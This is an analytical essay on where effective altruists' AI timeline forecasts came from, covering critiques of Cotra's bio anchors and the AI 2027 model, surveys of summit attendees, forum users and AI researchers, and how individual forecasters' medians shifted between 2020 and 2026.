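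Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued for shorter timelines in 2022. He guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed, although he had two more years of data. He also criticised her for using a single value for algorithmic efficiency instead of a range. If she had given equal chances to growth of 30%, 70% and 200% a year, the middle requirement would have come within reach after about 22, 18 or 13 years, using Alexander's 3.6 and changing nothing else. Her forecast would then have given the early 2030s a much higher probability than the roughly 10% it did.

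It is harder to find anyone these critics persuaded. Davidson thanks both Yudkowsky and Hobbhahn in his acknowledgements, but he kept a rate of algorithmic progress close to Cotra's in his model. Timing may explain part of this, since his report was almost final before ChatGPT came out. Cotra shortened her timeline in 2022 and attributed the change largely to further thought and conversation rather than to events in the world.

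One reader of Alexander's 2026 post interpreted that revision less charitably, suggesting that social pressure had perhaps settled the answer in advance and that Cotra would have adjusted another input if her estimate of algorithmic progress had been faster. Alexander replied that Cotra had little choice about that number because only one suitable study existed. The reader answered that the revision had brought her date forward through about five changes, none of them a plain increase in algorithmic progress, so she must have had room to choose elsewhere. Nobody can rerun the report to settle this, but Cotra's open invitation to readers to change the number somewhat supports Alexander's view.

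In 2022, two forum users who weren't looking for a particular answer "red-teamed" Karnofsky's forecast, meaning they set out to find its faults. They compared it with the three underlying reports that gave dated probabilities, which ranged from 8% to 25% for 2036, and judged it reasonable. They also noted that six of the nine pieces Karnofsky cited were Open Philanthropy's own analyses. After reading an earlier draft of their critique, Karnofsky added a footnote about which reports had gone through outside review, but he didn't change his forecast. The pair had tested whether his dates followed from the reports without testing the reports' inputs, so even a perfect check of this kind would have missed the algorithmic error.

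Davidson welcomed independent analysis, and not all of it came from people who wanted AI to arrive sooner. Some of his critics argued for later dates. Kannegieter sent him five arguments for longer timelines and published them with his encouragement. Another reader examined the model's code to explain a result that seemed odd, and thanked Davidson for improving a "quite critical" post.

### The AI 2027 model

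By 2025 many people were taking their dates from a newer source, *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research becomes automated within about two years. It is the best-known successor to bio anchors, and was written by a group including Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and Alexander, who later scored bio anchors in 2026. One of the methods behind its timeline started from time horizons, the testing organisation METR's measurements of how long a task an AI can complete, judged by the time a skilled person would need.

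In June 2025 a critic who writes as titotal published a long examination of the model. A central target was a version of the forecast in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes five months. All later doublings, however many, then fit into a fixed period, because

5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months.

On this curve the horizon becomes infinite in just over four years, and the starting point makes little difference. AI that needs 15 doublings to reach the goal gets there in about 40 months, while AI that starts from a horizon 33,000 times shorter, and so needs 30 doublings, gets there in about 48. With a constant doubling time, the shorter starting horizon would add more than six years. titotal argued that a curve with these properties needed more justification than it was given.

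Lifland replied publicly, accepted some of the criticisms, defended the general approach, and revised the model with his colleagues. His response was quicker and more direct than the one bio anchors' critics got on algorithmic progress. The team has since built a new model that uses time horizons only to estimate how much effective compute an automated programmer would need. Forecasters who abandoned Cotra's anchors years ago therefore still use her central quantity, and an error in measuring it could affect many of their dates at once.

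### Who had read the arguments

Careful readers didn't always adopt the dates in these reports. Alexander's 2022 review covered Cotra's method, Yudkowsky's objections and several rounds of replies. According to a comment on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he concluded, "I do not make an update of literally zero upon reading it". Someone who adopted 2050 from Cotra's report without reading the criticism would have changed their view much more, on less evidence.

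The discussion under Crox's 2025 update suggests that even interested people could miss this work. One commenter couldn't understand why an update to what they considered the best available model had received about a tenth as many upvotes as a recent fictional story about AI taking over in two years. Another hadn't noticed the update until Lifland sent it to them. Upvotes are a poor measure of readership and two commenters are very few, but this is about as much evidence as anyone has on the question.

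The documents show that a shared input was wrong and that it pushed at least Cotra's and Davidson's dates in the same direction. Nostalgebraist and Hobbhahn had publicly criticised that input before Epoch's data showed how large the error was. Any effective altruist could have read the criticism and adopted an earlier date in response, but nobody has counted how many did, or how many had read Cotra's report.

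## Surveys of the forecasts themselves

Several surveys have collected AI timelines from effective altruists and others. If most effective altruists had borrowed their timelines from a few sources, their dates should be close together, and in one recent survey they are. But the respondents mostly gave a year without explaining how they had reached it, and dates can be close for reasons other than copying.

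### Fifty-nine forecasts before a summit

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in AI safety and in work on other threats to humanity's survival. In February 2026 the organisers asked upcoming attendees for the year by which they saw a 50% chance that "we will have developed AGI", and 59 respondents agreed to have their answers published.

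The survey defined AGI as an AI system or collection of systems that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. A role counted as automatable if machines could do it better and more cheaply than a person, even if no employer had adopted them.

The median answer was 2033. The middle half ran from 2031 to 2036, and the full range was 2027 to 2045. About 22% of respondents gave 2030 or earlier, and 73% gave 2035 or earlier. Several said they gave later dates because of physical jobs. One would have answered one to three years earlier for computer work alone.

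### How agreement can arise without copying

Suppose 100 people each work out a median date on their own, and one median falls in each year from 2027 to 2126. The middle half of their dates spans about 50 years. If they all then hear a forecaster they trust say 2033, and each gives that date 80% of the weight, everyone's distance from 2033 shrinks to a fifth and the middle half spans about 10 years.

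Now suppose that nobody listens to the forecaster. A conference invites only the 20 people whose medians are 2046 or earlier, because they are the ones who found AI urgent enough to work on. The middle half of their dates also covers about 10 years, so a survey would find as much agreement among these 20 as among the 100 followers, even though none of the 20 deferred to anyone.

Shared evidence can also bring forecasts close together. One voter in an EA Forum poll answered 2035, explaining that they had extrapolated METR's graph of the tasks AI can complete, which suggested a superhuman programmer soon, and then added some years for kinds of work where AI was improving more slowly. If a hundred people did this separately, they would arrive at similar dates, and each could fairly call theirs an independent impression, but any error in METR's measurements would affect them all.

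Wide disagreement doesn't show that people thought for themselves. If half of a group copies a forecaster who says 2030 and the other half copies one who says 2060, the group will disagree widely even though no member has examined the question.

### Who was invited

The critic titotal raised the selection problem in the discussion of the summit results. People who think AGI is very far away have less reason to make a career in AI safety, so few of them become leaders in it. People who worry about the present harms of AI but don't expect AGI soon often call themselves AI ethicists, and titotal thought they were unlikely to attend a summit on existential security.

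*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) discusses a 2012–2013 poll by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. Of its 170 respondents, 72 had taken part in a conference on AGI, and only 29 were among the 100 most cited authors in AI. People who choose to work on general intelligence may well be predisposed to expect it early.

Another commenter, Jan, objected more broadly to the summit survey. He thought the organisers had chosen people whose beliefs matched those of a particular circle, which he identified by two of its shared offices, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. In his view, this circle represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. He described an "echo chamber" in which the organisers invited like-minded people, told them to read memos by some of the circle's central figures, polled them, and presented the results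 as what leaders in the field agreed on.

The organiser who replied agreed that the event selected for people focused on existential risk, but thought Jan had overstated the influence of the memos. The team highlighted some memos at first but soon switched to ranking them by attendees' votes. Many attendees would have thought about the survey's questions long before, and the organiser believed, without full data, that many had answered before reading the memos.

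Jan's complaint about the memos was more about funding than about AGI forecasts. The memos he mentioned argued for more work on the risk that people will use AI to seize power, and the survey also asked which risks deserved more resources. Those memos could have changed answers to that question without changing anyone's AGI forecast much. If the organisers recorded when each person responded, they could check this by comparing early answers with late ones.

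Who was invited matters more for the dates. One commenter listed five groups outside the circle Jan had described: MIRI and its allies, campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine-learning researchers, people who study safety as a social and political problem, and people around Anthropic. An attendee estimated that about half of these groups were decently represented. Inviting more academics would probably have widened the range of dates, but inviting more people from MIRI or Anthropic might not have widened it much, because they also tend to expect powerful AI soon.

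### One person's doubt and a group's disagreement

Another commenter thought the survey understated how much AI timelines vary, and cited the group behind *AI 2027*. In January 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would arrive by 2027 and a 90% chance that it would arrive by 2195. Lifland gave the same probabilities for arrival by 2028 and 2165.

Someone replied that these ranges describe one person's uncertainty, while the summit results describe how much respondents' medians differ. If all 59 respondents had held exactly Kokotajlo's beliefs, they would all have given the same median year, even though each of them would have been unsure by more than a century.

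The summit survey collected some information about individual doubt. Forty-eight respondents also gave the year by which they saw a 25% chance of AGI, with a median answer of 2030. A typical respondent therefore put a quarter of the probability on roughly the next four years and another quarter on the three years after that. The survey had no question about the remaining half, which is where Kokotajlo's extra century lies. Each respondent thought AGI was as likely as not to come after their own date, so the range from 2031 to 2036 is not the period in which they expected it to arrive.

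### Polls of forum users

The polls in *Quick Polls on AI Timelines* were open to anyone on the EA Forum. They defined AGI as AI able to do the intellectual tasks that expert humans currently do; robotics was not required. The median forecast was 2035 for AGI and 2038.5 for the singularity, loosely described as the point beyond which nobody can predict or at which economic growth becomes explosive. About 15% of voters expected AGI by 2030.

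The median of 2038.5 was the midpoint between 2037 and 2040, two neighbouring positions on the scale, so no voter can have chosen it. The scale went year by year up to 2030 and then jumped to 2032, 2035, 2037 and 2040, with 2050 in the middle and "never" at the end. Anyone whose own median was 2033 or 2034 had to round it, and the author estimated that a continuous scale would have given about 2034 for AGI.

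People who had no estimate may also have taken one from the scale. One voter thought 25 years seemed about right, but with huge uncertainty, and 25 years is close to the middle of the scale. Another user couldn't name a median. They put the chance of AGI by 2035 below 0.01% but had no method for choosing among later years. A random number generator gave them 2158 and then 2083, and they couldn't say which was the better guess. A survey that asks for a date can easily miss people who think there is no basis for choosing one.

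The author took the wording of the AGI and singularity questions from LessWrong's 2023 community census to make the two sites comparable. The census drew 558 responses, and its medians were 2030 for AGI and 2040 for the singularity. That puts ten years between the two events, compared with only three or four for EA Forum users. But the census is older, so the five-year difference on AGI could reflect when people answered as much as which site they used. The two groups also overlap. Of the census respondents who answered whether they considered themselves effective altruists, 28% said they did and another 35% chose "sorta".

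LessWrong users disagreed more than the summit attendees did. The middle half of their answers ran from 2026 to 2035 for AGI and from 2033 to 2060 for the singularity. They disagreed partly because they interpreted the question differently. Of 425 people who gave an AGI date, 31 gave 2023 or an earlier year, and the census's author conceded that the wording gave some support to those who thought GPT had already met the description.

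The singularity answers also show why these surveys report medians. Dropping six answers with dates in the past moved the average from 2051 to 2071, and then dropping a few far-future answers lowered it to 2059, while the median stayed at 2040 throughout.

Medians can hide what individuals believe. The EA Forum poll also asked when the world would get "crazy", for example through mass unemployment or very fast economic growth. The median answer was about a year later than the median for AGI, but when the poll's author matched each person's two answers, the gap was about three years. The author expected things to get crazy six years before AGI and attributed this partly to Epoch's economic modelling, making them one of the few participants who named a source.

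The author suspected that people working on AI were more likely to vote. If so, effective altruists as a whole expect AGI later than 2035, and the AI safety specialists among them expect it earlier.

### What people think their peers expect

People who defer to a community have to guess what it believes, and they may guess wrong. AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, tested this in 2024 by surveying about 250 effective altruists and 125 alignment researchers. Participants rated how much they agreed with various statements, then how much they thought their community agreed.

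The statements shown to the alignment researchers included one about expecting AGI within the next five years. Most of the researchers didn't expect it, but they predicted that their colleagues generally did. Responses to a similar statement about superintelligent AI followed much the same pattern. AE Studio reported no timeline results for the effective altruists, but found that they overestimated how promising their community considered work on AI risk.

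This result counts against simple deference to the field's consensus. Researchers who thought their field expected AGI within five years, but didn't expect it themselves, can't have adopted what they saw as the consensus. They may still have moved partway towards it, or deferred to particular people who expected AGI later.

The mistake could still pull people towards earlier dates. Suppose most researchers in 2024 privately expected AGI around 2034 but believed that the field expected it in 2028. A newcomer with no opinion who asked what the field thought would hear 2028. An established researcher who averaged their own date with the supposed consensus would start saying 2031. Forecasts would then move earlier even though nobody had learned anything new about AI.

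The researchers may have based their picture of the field on its most prominent members. AE Studio also invited written comments and used a language model to summarise them. One theme was that the field is small, insular and overly influenced by a few thought leaders, but AE Studio did not report how many people said this.

The sample has problems too. AE Studio recruited people through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. One participant admitted that the donation to AI Safety Camp, a training programme, had been a strong motivation, and was unsure whether they counted as an alignment researcher. More alignment respondents chose that charity than any other. AE Studio replied that only seven of 124 respondents had reported involvement with the programme and that about 80% of the sample had funding for their work.

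Rethink Priorities' EA Survey reaches far more effective altruists than AE Studio's survey, and a Rethink Priorities researcher used it to dispute AE Studio's findings about causes. The figures in that exchange didn't include AGI dates, so we can't tell from them whether effective altruists also misjudge each other's timelines.

### Tasks, occupations and 69 years

AI researchers, most of whom have no connection to effective altruism, serve as a comparison group. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports AI Impacts' survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. They answered in autumn 2023, so their forecast dates are now mainly of historical interest, but the effects of question wording on their answers are still relevant.

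Some respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when "full automation of labor" would arrive, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The researchers asked both groups to consider when this would be feasible, not when employers would adopt it. They fitted a curve to the three pairs of years and probabilities each person gave, then averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047 for high-level machine intelligence, based on 1,714 people, and in 2116 for full automation of labor, based on 774.

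An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so if machines can do every task by 2047, it is hard to see why any occupation should take another 69 years to automate. The gap has been more than sixty years each time AI Impacts has asked. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017), which covers 352 researchers who answered in 2016, had already put full automation of labour 122 years away.

Grace and colleagues don't know why answers about tasks and occupations differed, but they suggest several possibilities. Only respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or thought about adoption despite being told not to.

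The order of the questions may also have mattered. Before estimating when all occupations would be automated, respondents did the same for four specific ones, including surgeon and AI researcher, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. They most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, the category closest to their own work. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for all occupations.

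The form of the question also affected the answers. Half of the respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the event. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For tasks, the 50% date was 17 years away with the first form and 34 years away with the second. Grace and colleagues weighted the two equally because they don't know which is more accurate.

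Wording can matter even more when the event seems remote. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, people who answered in percentages gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100. According to a critic on the EA Forum, switching to a "1 in X" format changed the estimate by a factor of 750,000, which would make it about 1 in 15 million.

These effects make it hard to judge how far the summit attendees differed from AI researchers. The summit's definition was about jobs, like the question that produced 2116, and the attendees' forecast was 83 years earlier than that. It was 14 years earlier than the researchers' answer about tasks. It was only seven years earlier than the forecast of about 2040 from researchers who were asked about tasks and, like the attendees, named a year for a given probability. The attendees also had an easier target than the researchers did on either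 question, because it was 90% of roles rather than all of them, and they had seen two more years of progress.

### How widely AI researchers disagreed

AI researchers differed from one another far more than the summit attendees did. According to one commenter's reading of a chart that pooled the answers on tasks and occupations, the middle half of the researchers' medians spanned at least 75 years, from about 2045 to some time after 2120, compared with five years at the summit. Another commenter thought the summit's more practical target of 90% might explain the difference, but the first thought it was mostly due to the choice of people.

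Some of that 75-year span must come from the questionnaire, because the chart combined people asked about tasks with people asked about occupations, and that difference in wording alone moves the date by decades. Everyone at the summit, by contrast, answered the same question. But Grace and colleagues found a wide range of predictions on the task question alone, so the wording can't account for the whole span.

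Carelessness may also explain some of the disagreement. In the pooled data, at least a quarter of the researchers were certain that full automation would be feasible by 2103, and a reader of the chart objected that such people didn't sound like experts. Few AI researchers seemed to know how much they disagreed with each other. Of 671 who compared their own view on machine intelligence with that of the typical AI researcher, 44% thought they differed "not much" and 10% "a lot".

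It is also unclear how well the respondents represent their field. In 2016, only 21% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part. In the discussion under *2022 AI expert survey results*, one participant had no data on this kind of selection and couldn't think of a good way to measure it. A partial remedy from the same discussion is to collect basic facts about the people who don't respond, see which groups are missing, and check whether those groups tend to give earlier or later dates. In the 2023 survey, respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the rest. If they had also been more likely to respond, the overall date would have been too early.

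### Forecasters and security officials

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a standing panel of experts on AI, known as LEAP, which includes 76 computer scientists and 76 people from industry. An early summary also had a wording problem. It said that experts gave a 28% chance to a scenario of slow AI progress. In the discussion under *Introducing LEAP* (2025), a commenter objected that the panel members hadn't given probabilities, but had predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match. These numbers can be very different. For example, a candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a much better than 55% chance of winning. The institute reworded its report.

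Some people outside effective altruism also expect AGI soon. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) comes from a project to survey policymakers, military planners and technical experts. An interview published as *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* gives the main result: most respondents expected "AGI-like systems" within a few years. The institute ran the project with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, and this partnership may have affected who took part. Officials could also have taken their dates from AI companies or from the same forecasters effective altruists trust.

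The table sets out the events behind the main dates.

| Who answered | What they were dating | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | AI that can automate more than 90% of roles in the 2025 economy | 2033 |
| EA Forum poll voters | AI that can do experts' intellectual tasks | 2035 |
| LessWrong census, 2023 | The same | 2030 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 |
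| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every occupation | 2116 |

The gap between LessWrong users and AI researchers on tasks is the most informative, because both groups answered in 2023 and could see the same public progress in AI. Their dates were 17 years apart, or about ten counting only the researchers who named a year, as LessWrong users did. Shared evidence alone therefore doesn't explain why LessWrong users expected AGI so early. The definitions explain some of the gap, since the researchers' dates covered all tasks, not only intellectual ones. The rest probably comes from who uses the site and how they interpret the evidence, and they may well have learned those interpretations from one another.

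### Close on dates, far apart on danger

The summit attendees nearly agreed about when AGI would arrive, but their estimates of the chance that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100 varied widely. The median estimate was 25%, the middle half ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

Attendees' forecast dates were closer together than their estimates of risk. If attendees had simply adopted the views of those around them, they would probably have agreed about the risk too. Public evidence may explain the difference, since anyone can follow METR's measurements and nobody has a comparable graph for the chance of catastrophe. Copying well-known forecasters could also explain it. By 2026 the best-known forecasters had mostly settled on fairly early dates, while well-known estimates of the risk still ranged from a few per cent to near certainty, so people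 who copied different forecasters would have ended up with similar dates and very different estimates of risk.

Attendees with earlier dates tended to see more danger, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in dates account for about 6% of the variation in their risk estimates. The low correlation is weak evidence against the idea that people had adopted a complete set of beliefs from one source. It is weak partly because attendees interpreted the risk question in different ways. One, for example, wouldn't count it as a loss of power if people as they are today were gone but human preferences still had a major influence on the future.

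## How forecasts moved from 2020 to 2026

In 2021 Eli Lifland's median year for AGI was about 2060, and Daniel Kokotajlo's was 2029. By April 2025, when they published *AI 2027* with their colleagues, Lifland's median was 2031 and Kokotajlo's was 2028. The gap had shrunk from 31 years to three, almost entirely because Lifland's forecast changed. He may have been following Kokotajlo, or new AI systems may have led him to a conclusion that Kokotajlo had reached sooner.

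Few people have left a good enough record to check how their forecasts changed. These two have, because AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, went back through their old posts and statements. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which the group published in January 2026, lists each man's medians, usually with a reason for the change. The table shows the main medians alongside forecasts from Cotra and Metaculus.

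| Forecaster | Event | Median, with the date of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Training a transformative AI becomes affordable | 2050 (2020) |
| Cotra | Transformative AI, with a lower bar than in 2020 | 2040 (August 2022) |
| Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2050 (early 2020), 2030 (November 2020), 2029 (August 2021), 2027 (December 2022), 2028 (February 2025), December 2030 (January 2026), about mid-2029 (April 2026) |
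| Lifland | The same | 2060 (2021), 2050 (July 2022), 2038 (January 2024), 2035 (mid-2024), 2031 (April 2025), 2033 (July 2025), January 2035 (January 2026), about mid-2033 (April 2026) |
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder: an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work | Late 2029 (about January 2026), mid-2028 (April 2026) |
| Lifland | The same | Early 2032 (about January 2026), mid-2030 (April 2026) |
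| Metaculus | "General AI": one system passes a set of demanding tests, including a robotics task | 2045 (April 2022) |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI": one system passes easier tests, including conversation, school mathematics and an Atari game | 2032 (April 2022), November 2027 (late 2025), August 2028 (July 2026) |

Even one person's dates aren't always comparable. Cotra's 2020 date was for when training would become affordable, and on a 2021 episode of the AXRP podcast she said transformative AI might come earlier or later than that. In 2020 she pictured a system that could do almost everything a remote worker does. By 2022 she thought automating most machine-learning research would be enough to make AI transformative, because it would speed up everything else. She ranked this first among her reasons for moving her date ten years earlier, a change that Stein-Perlman (2022) announced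 on the EA Forum in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*.

In March 2026, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the software-engineering forecasts she had made in January already felt "much too conservative". This is her most recent statement, and it gives no median year. She now works at METR, which measures AI's software-engineering abilities.

Kokotajlo's series also mixes targets. His 2030 date from November 2020 was for a "point of no return", while his 2027 date from November 2023 was for automating 99% of fully remote jobs. In August 2026 the whole group changed what it was forecasting. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says the group's dates got slightly earlier, but they now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. Assumptions like this can change a forecast a lot. *Updating my AI timelines*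 weakly favors transformative AI before 2039 if nothing intervenes, but puts it later after allowing for coordinated delays, unrelated catastrophes and a 15% chance of being fundamentally wrong.

The table leaves out community polls because LessWrong's 2023 census and the later EA Forum poll surveyed users of different sites, so comparing them doesn't show how either group's forecasts changed.

### The reasons they gave

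Kokotajlo's largest recent change in his forecast, from 2050 to 2030, happened during 2020. OpenAI released GPT-3 in the middle of that year, and Cotra posted her draft report in September. Kokotajlo responded to GPT-3 by putting his own numbers into Cotra's model.

In February 2025 Kokotajlo moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028, mainly because an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had convinced him. He added that the argument had probably convinced him because events, such as a slowdown in the gains from larger training runs, had already shaped his intuitions. If he couldn't separate the argument's effect from that of the events, an outsider is unlikely to be able to.

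Lifland's early forecasts drew heavily on other people's views. His 2021 forecast roughly matched Karnofsky's, and he was also discounting the views of AI safety people, whom he thought biased towards early dates. He moved to 2050 in July 2022, and the AI Futures Project's 2026 summary quotes him as saying he had badly underestimated progress on two AI benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. In a comment at the time, he also listed Kokotajlo's work as a reason and said he had originally started from roughly Cotra's report, so someone who read only the summary would wrongly think he was responding purely to events.

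Lifland no longer remembered exactly why he had moved his forecast to 2038 by January 2024, though he suspected GPT-4 and perhaps Cotra's 2022 update. He had also forgotten why he moved it to 2035 a few months later, but thought it was at least partly from spending time around people with shorter timelines. The cause of a change in July 2025 is clearer. After titotal criticized the *AI 2027* model, Lifland gave corrections to it as one reason for moving his forecast later by two years.

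Deferring to other researchers made Kokotajlo's forecast for an automated coder roughly six months later in a simple model from the August 2026 update. In the model, AI makes programmers twice as fast today and must make them 20 times as fast to count as an automated coder. The model tracks the speed-up minus one, which must grow from 1 to 19, or about 4.2 doublings. Kokotajlo took surveys of Anthropic's staff to suggest that each doubling takes about 3.6 months, but he used five months, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who both thought progress was slower. The wait is about 15 months at his own rate and 21 months at the rate he used.

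Kokotajlo was struck that three ways of forecasting when the automated coder would arrive gave him basically the same answer, and he became somewhat more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, so they could share his mistakes. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges in a footnote that the group may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming what it already believed.

### The reflection problem

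When members of a group change their views together, the changes alone don't show whether the members influenced one another or responded to the same news. The economist Charles Manski described this general difficulty in 1993 and named it the reflection problem. Similarly, someone who knew nothing about mirrors couldn't tell, just from seeing a person and their reflection move together, which one was causing the other to move.

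Suppose a trusted forecaster moves her median L years earlier after some news, and her readers move theirs F years earlier. Let b be the number of years they would have moved on the news alone, and c the number of years they move for each year that she does. Then

F = b + cL.

If she and her readers all move their forecasts by four years, b could be 4 and c could be 0, meaning nobody copied her. If b is 0 and c is 1, their whole change came from copying her. If b is 2 and c is 0.5, half of it came from the news and half from her. All three pairs fit the data perfectly, and surveying a thousand more readers wouldn't show which is right if they had also moved by four years.

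Other people's views also influence the forecasters. Kokotajlo and Lifland learned from each other, and both listen to people inside AI companies. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reported that some company researchers the group respects expected AI research to be automated even sooner than the group did. The group gave these claims some weight, but not much. One LessWrong commenter gave more weight to such views, moving their forecast to 2027 or 2028 after reading posts by OpenAI and xAI employees, reasoning that these employees had inside information.

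### Before and after ChatGPT

Much of the shift toward shorter timelines came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which Yudkowsky treated as the turning point in respectable opinion. By July 2022, Lifland had shortened his timeline by ten years, and Cotra had done the same by August.

In *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines* (19 April 2022), Gaensbauer wrote that among several hundred people in effective altruism who focus on the long-term future, a growing share had become convinced over the previous year that AI smarter than humans would arrive much sooner than people used to predict. He had read dozens of their opinions but almost never found a number of years. From how they talked, he wouldn't have been surprised if they meant 10 to 20 years, 5 to 10, or even 2 or 3.

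The main reply to him listed Metaculus's medians, remarks by two founders of DeepMind, a bet between Yudkowsky and Christiano, and Cotra's model, but no forecasts from the people he had been reading. The Metaculus medians were 2032 for weakly general AI and 2045 for general AI, later than the most alarmed talk implied. This could mean that people were passing on a sense of alarm without having forecasts, or that they had forecasts and didn't like to publish them.

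The same reply warned that recent developments had drawn new forecasters to Metaculus, who could lower the median even if no existing forecaster changed their mind. A later EA Forum comment put a Metaculus forecast for AGI at 2056 to 2058 in March 2022. If that was the same question that stood at 2045 on 20 April, the median fell by more than ten years within weeks, seven months before ChatGPT was released, but the median alone doesn't show how much of the fall was due to newcomers.

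Five days after ChatGPT came out, Leong (2022) asked the EA Forum, *Have your timelines changed as a result of ChatGPT?* Hardly anyone who answered reported a different date for AGI. Geoffrey Miller's timeline hadn't changed much, although he now expected narrower AI to disrupt teaching and other work sooner. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, thought that GPT-3 could already do almost everything ChatGPT did, with more effort from the user, and that the new part was an easier interface.

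Leong's timeline estimate hadn't changed much either, because he had already seen other language models. But ChatGPT had made his intuitions about short timelines "feel a lot more real". A survey of median years would have missed this shift that week. If he had lowered his estimate six months later, the survey would have linked the change to some other event or to someone else's influence.

Another user suspected that most people on the forum didn't have timelines, "just vibes", and that they treated any alarming new system as proof that their vibes had been right. If so, it's impossible to say whether those people's forecasts moved, because they didn't have any.

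The people who replied had mostly been following language models already, so they had little to learn from ChatGPT. Members who had never tried GPT-3 had far more to learn, and they were less likely to answer questions about timelines. If they moved to earlier dates in 2023, they may have been catching up with evidence that specialists had seen in 2020. They may also have been adopting the specialists' dates, which they now heard much more often. ChatGPT's release gave everyone the same evidence and made AGI an ordinary subject of conversation in the same week, so b and L in the equation rose together.

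Reactions to GPT-4 don't separate them either. A year after the question about ChatGPT, one person replying to *How did you update on AI safety in 2023?* said GPT-4 hadn't changed their timeline, since only its ability to handle images had really surprised them. Another EA Forum user wasn't very surprised by either system but had come to think late dates less likely, because every year of steady progress leaves less time for an unexpected slowdown before AGI. Thousands of people could each reach that conclusion alone, and their timelines would still appear to move together.

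### When Metaculus and Kokotajlo parted

Some forecasts moved in opposite directions between late 2025 and mid-2026. Metaculus's median for weakly general AI moved later, from November 2027 to August 2028. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their automated-coder medians earlier by more than a year.

METR had published a faster trend for the length of task AI can complete, and new models had kept to it, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the length of task that an automated coder would have to manage, from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On a steady trend, this second change alone shortens the forecast by 1.6 doublings, or about six months. It rested on his judgement of one model, and others who had used that model could judge it differently.

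Metaculus's median date moved later by nine months while Kokotajlo's moved earlier, so the forecasters there can't all have been taking their dates from him, or from any single source that he was also following.

However, the two forecasts concern different events, and good news about coding may be weak evidence about an Atari game. Metaculus users could also have been following Kokotajlo with a delay, since his AGI median had moved later by more than two years during 2025. And the change may reflect little more than the passage of time. The Metaculus median was about two years away in late 2025 and still about two years away in July 2026. People who thought the event equally likely to happen in any given month, and who learned nothing new, would have pushed their median back by about a month every month.

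The Metaculus median is even weaker evidence about effective altruists, because they are only some of the site's users. Suppose they make up 20 of 100 forecasters and all of them already expect the event sooner than the median. If all 20 copy Kokotajlo and move their forecasts a year earlier, the median doesn't change, because the same number of forecasts remain on each side of it. If the other 80 then move theirs later, the median moves later, even though every effective altruist in the group moved earlier.

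Some evidence suggests that people close to the movement went the opposite way. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin (2026) said that his timeline had shortened by about a year, and he thought this was fairly typical of the people he reads. He named several causes, including useful AI agents arriving about a year sooner than he might have guessed and company revenues growing faster than almost anyone had expected. The people he reads may well read each other, so we can't tell from their agreement how much the evidence itself changed each person's view.

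Wiblin also said that most commentators were gloomy about AI agents in October 2025, but many were astonished by them two months later. Epoch's index, which combines scores on about 40 tests, had risen steadily throughout, and he concluded that moods about AI have swung since 2021 "somewhat independently of the underlying technical reality". That looks like people influencing each other's mood. But he also gave an explanation that doesn't require such influence. An agent that often fails at one step in a long job is useless, and a small, steady improvement can make it reliable enough to be worth using. Thousands of programmers could have noticed this separately in the same month.

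### Scoring the forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast how AI would progress during 2025. The AI Digest, the group that ran the survey, recruited participants mainly through its newsletter and social media. Half of the participants expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% expected this by 2040.

Participants forecast the best AI scores on five tests related to AI research. The median forecasts were very close to the actual scores on a set of open-ended machine-learning problems and a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. Participants somewhat overestimated progress on one programming test and underestimated it on tests of computer use and cybersecurity.

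People who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later did about equally well. On a leaderboard where scores ran from about −6 to 2, the by-2030 group averaged −0.014 and the later group 0.059. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about 39% of the time if the groups were equally good (p = 0.39).

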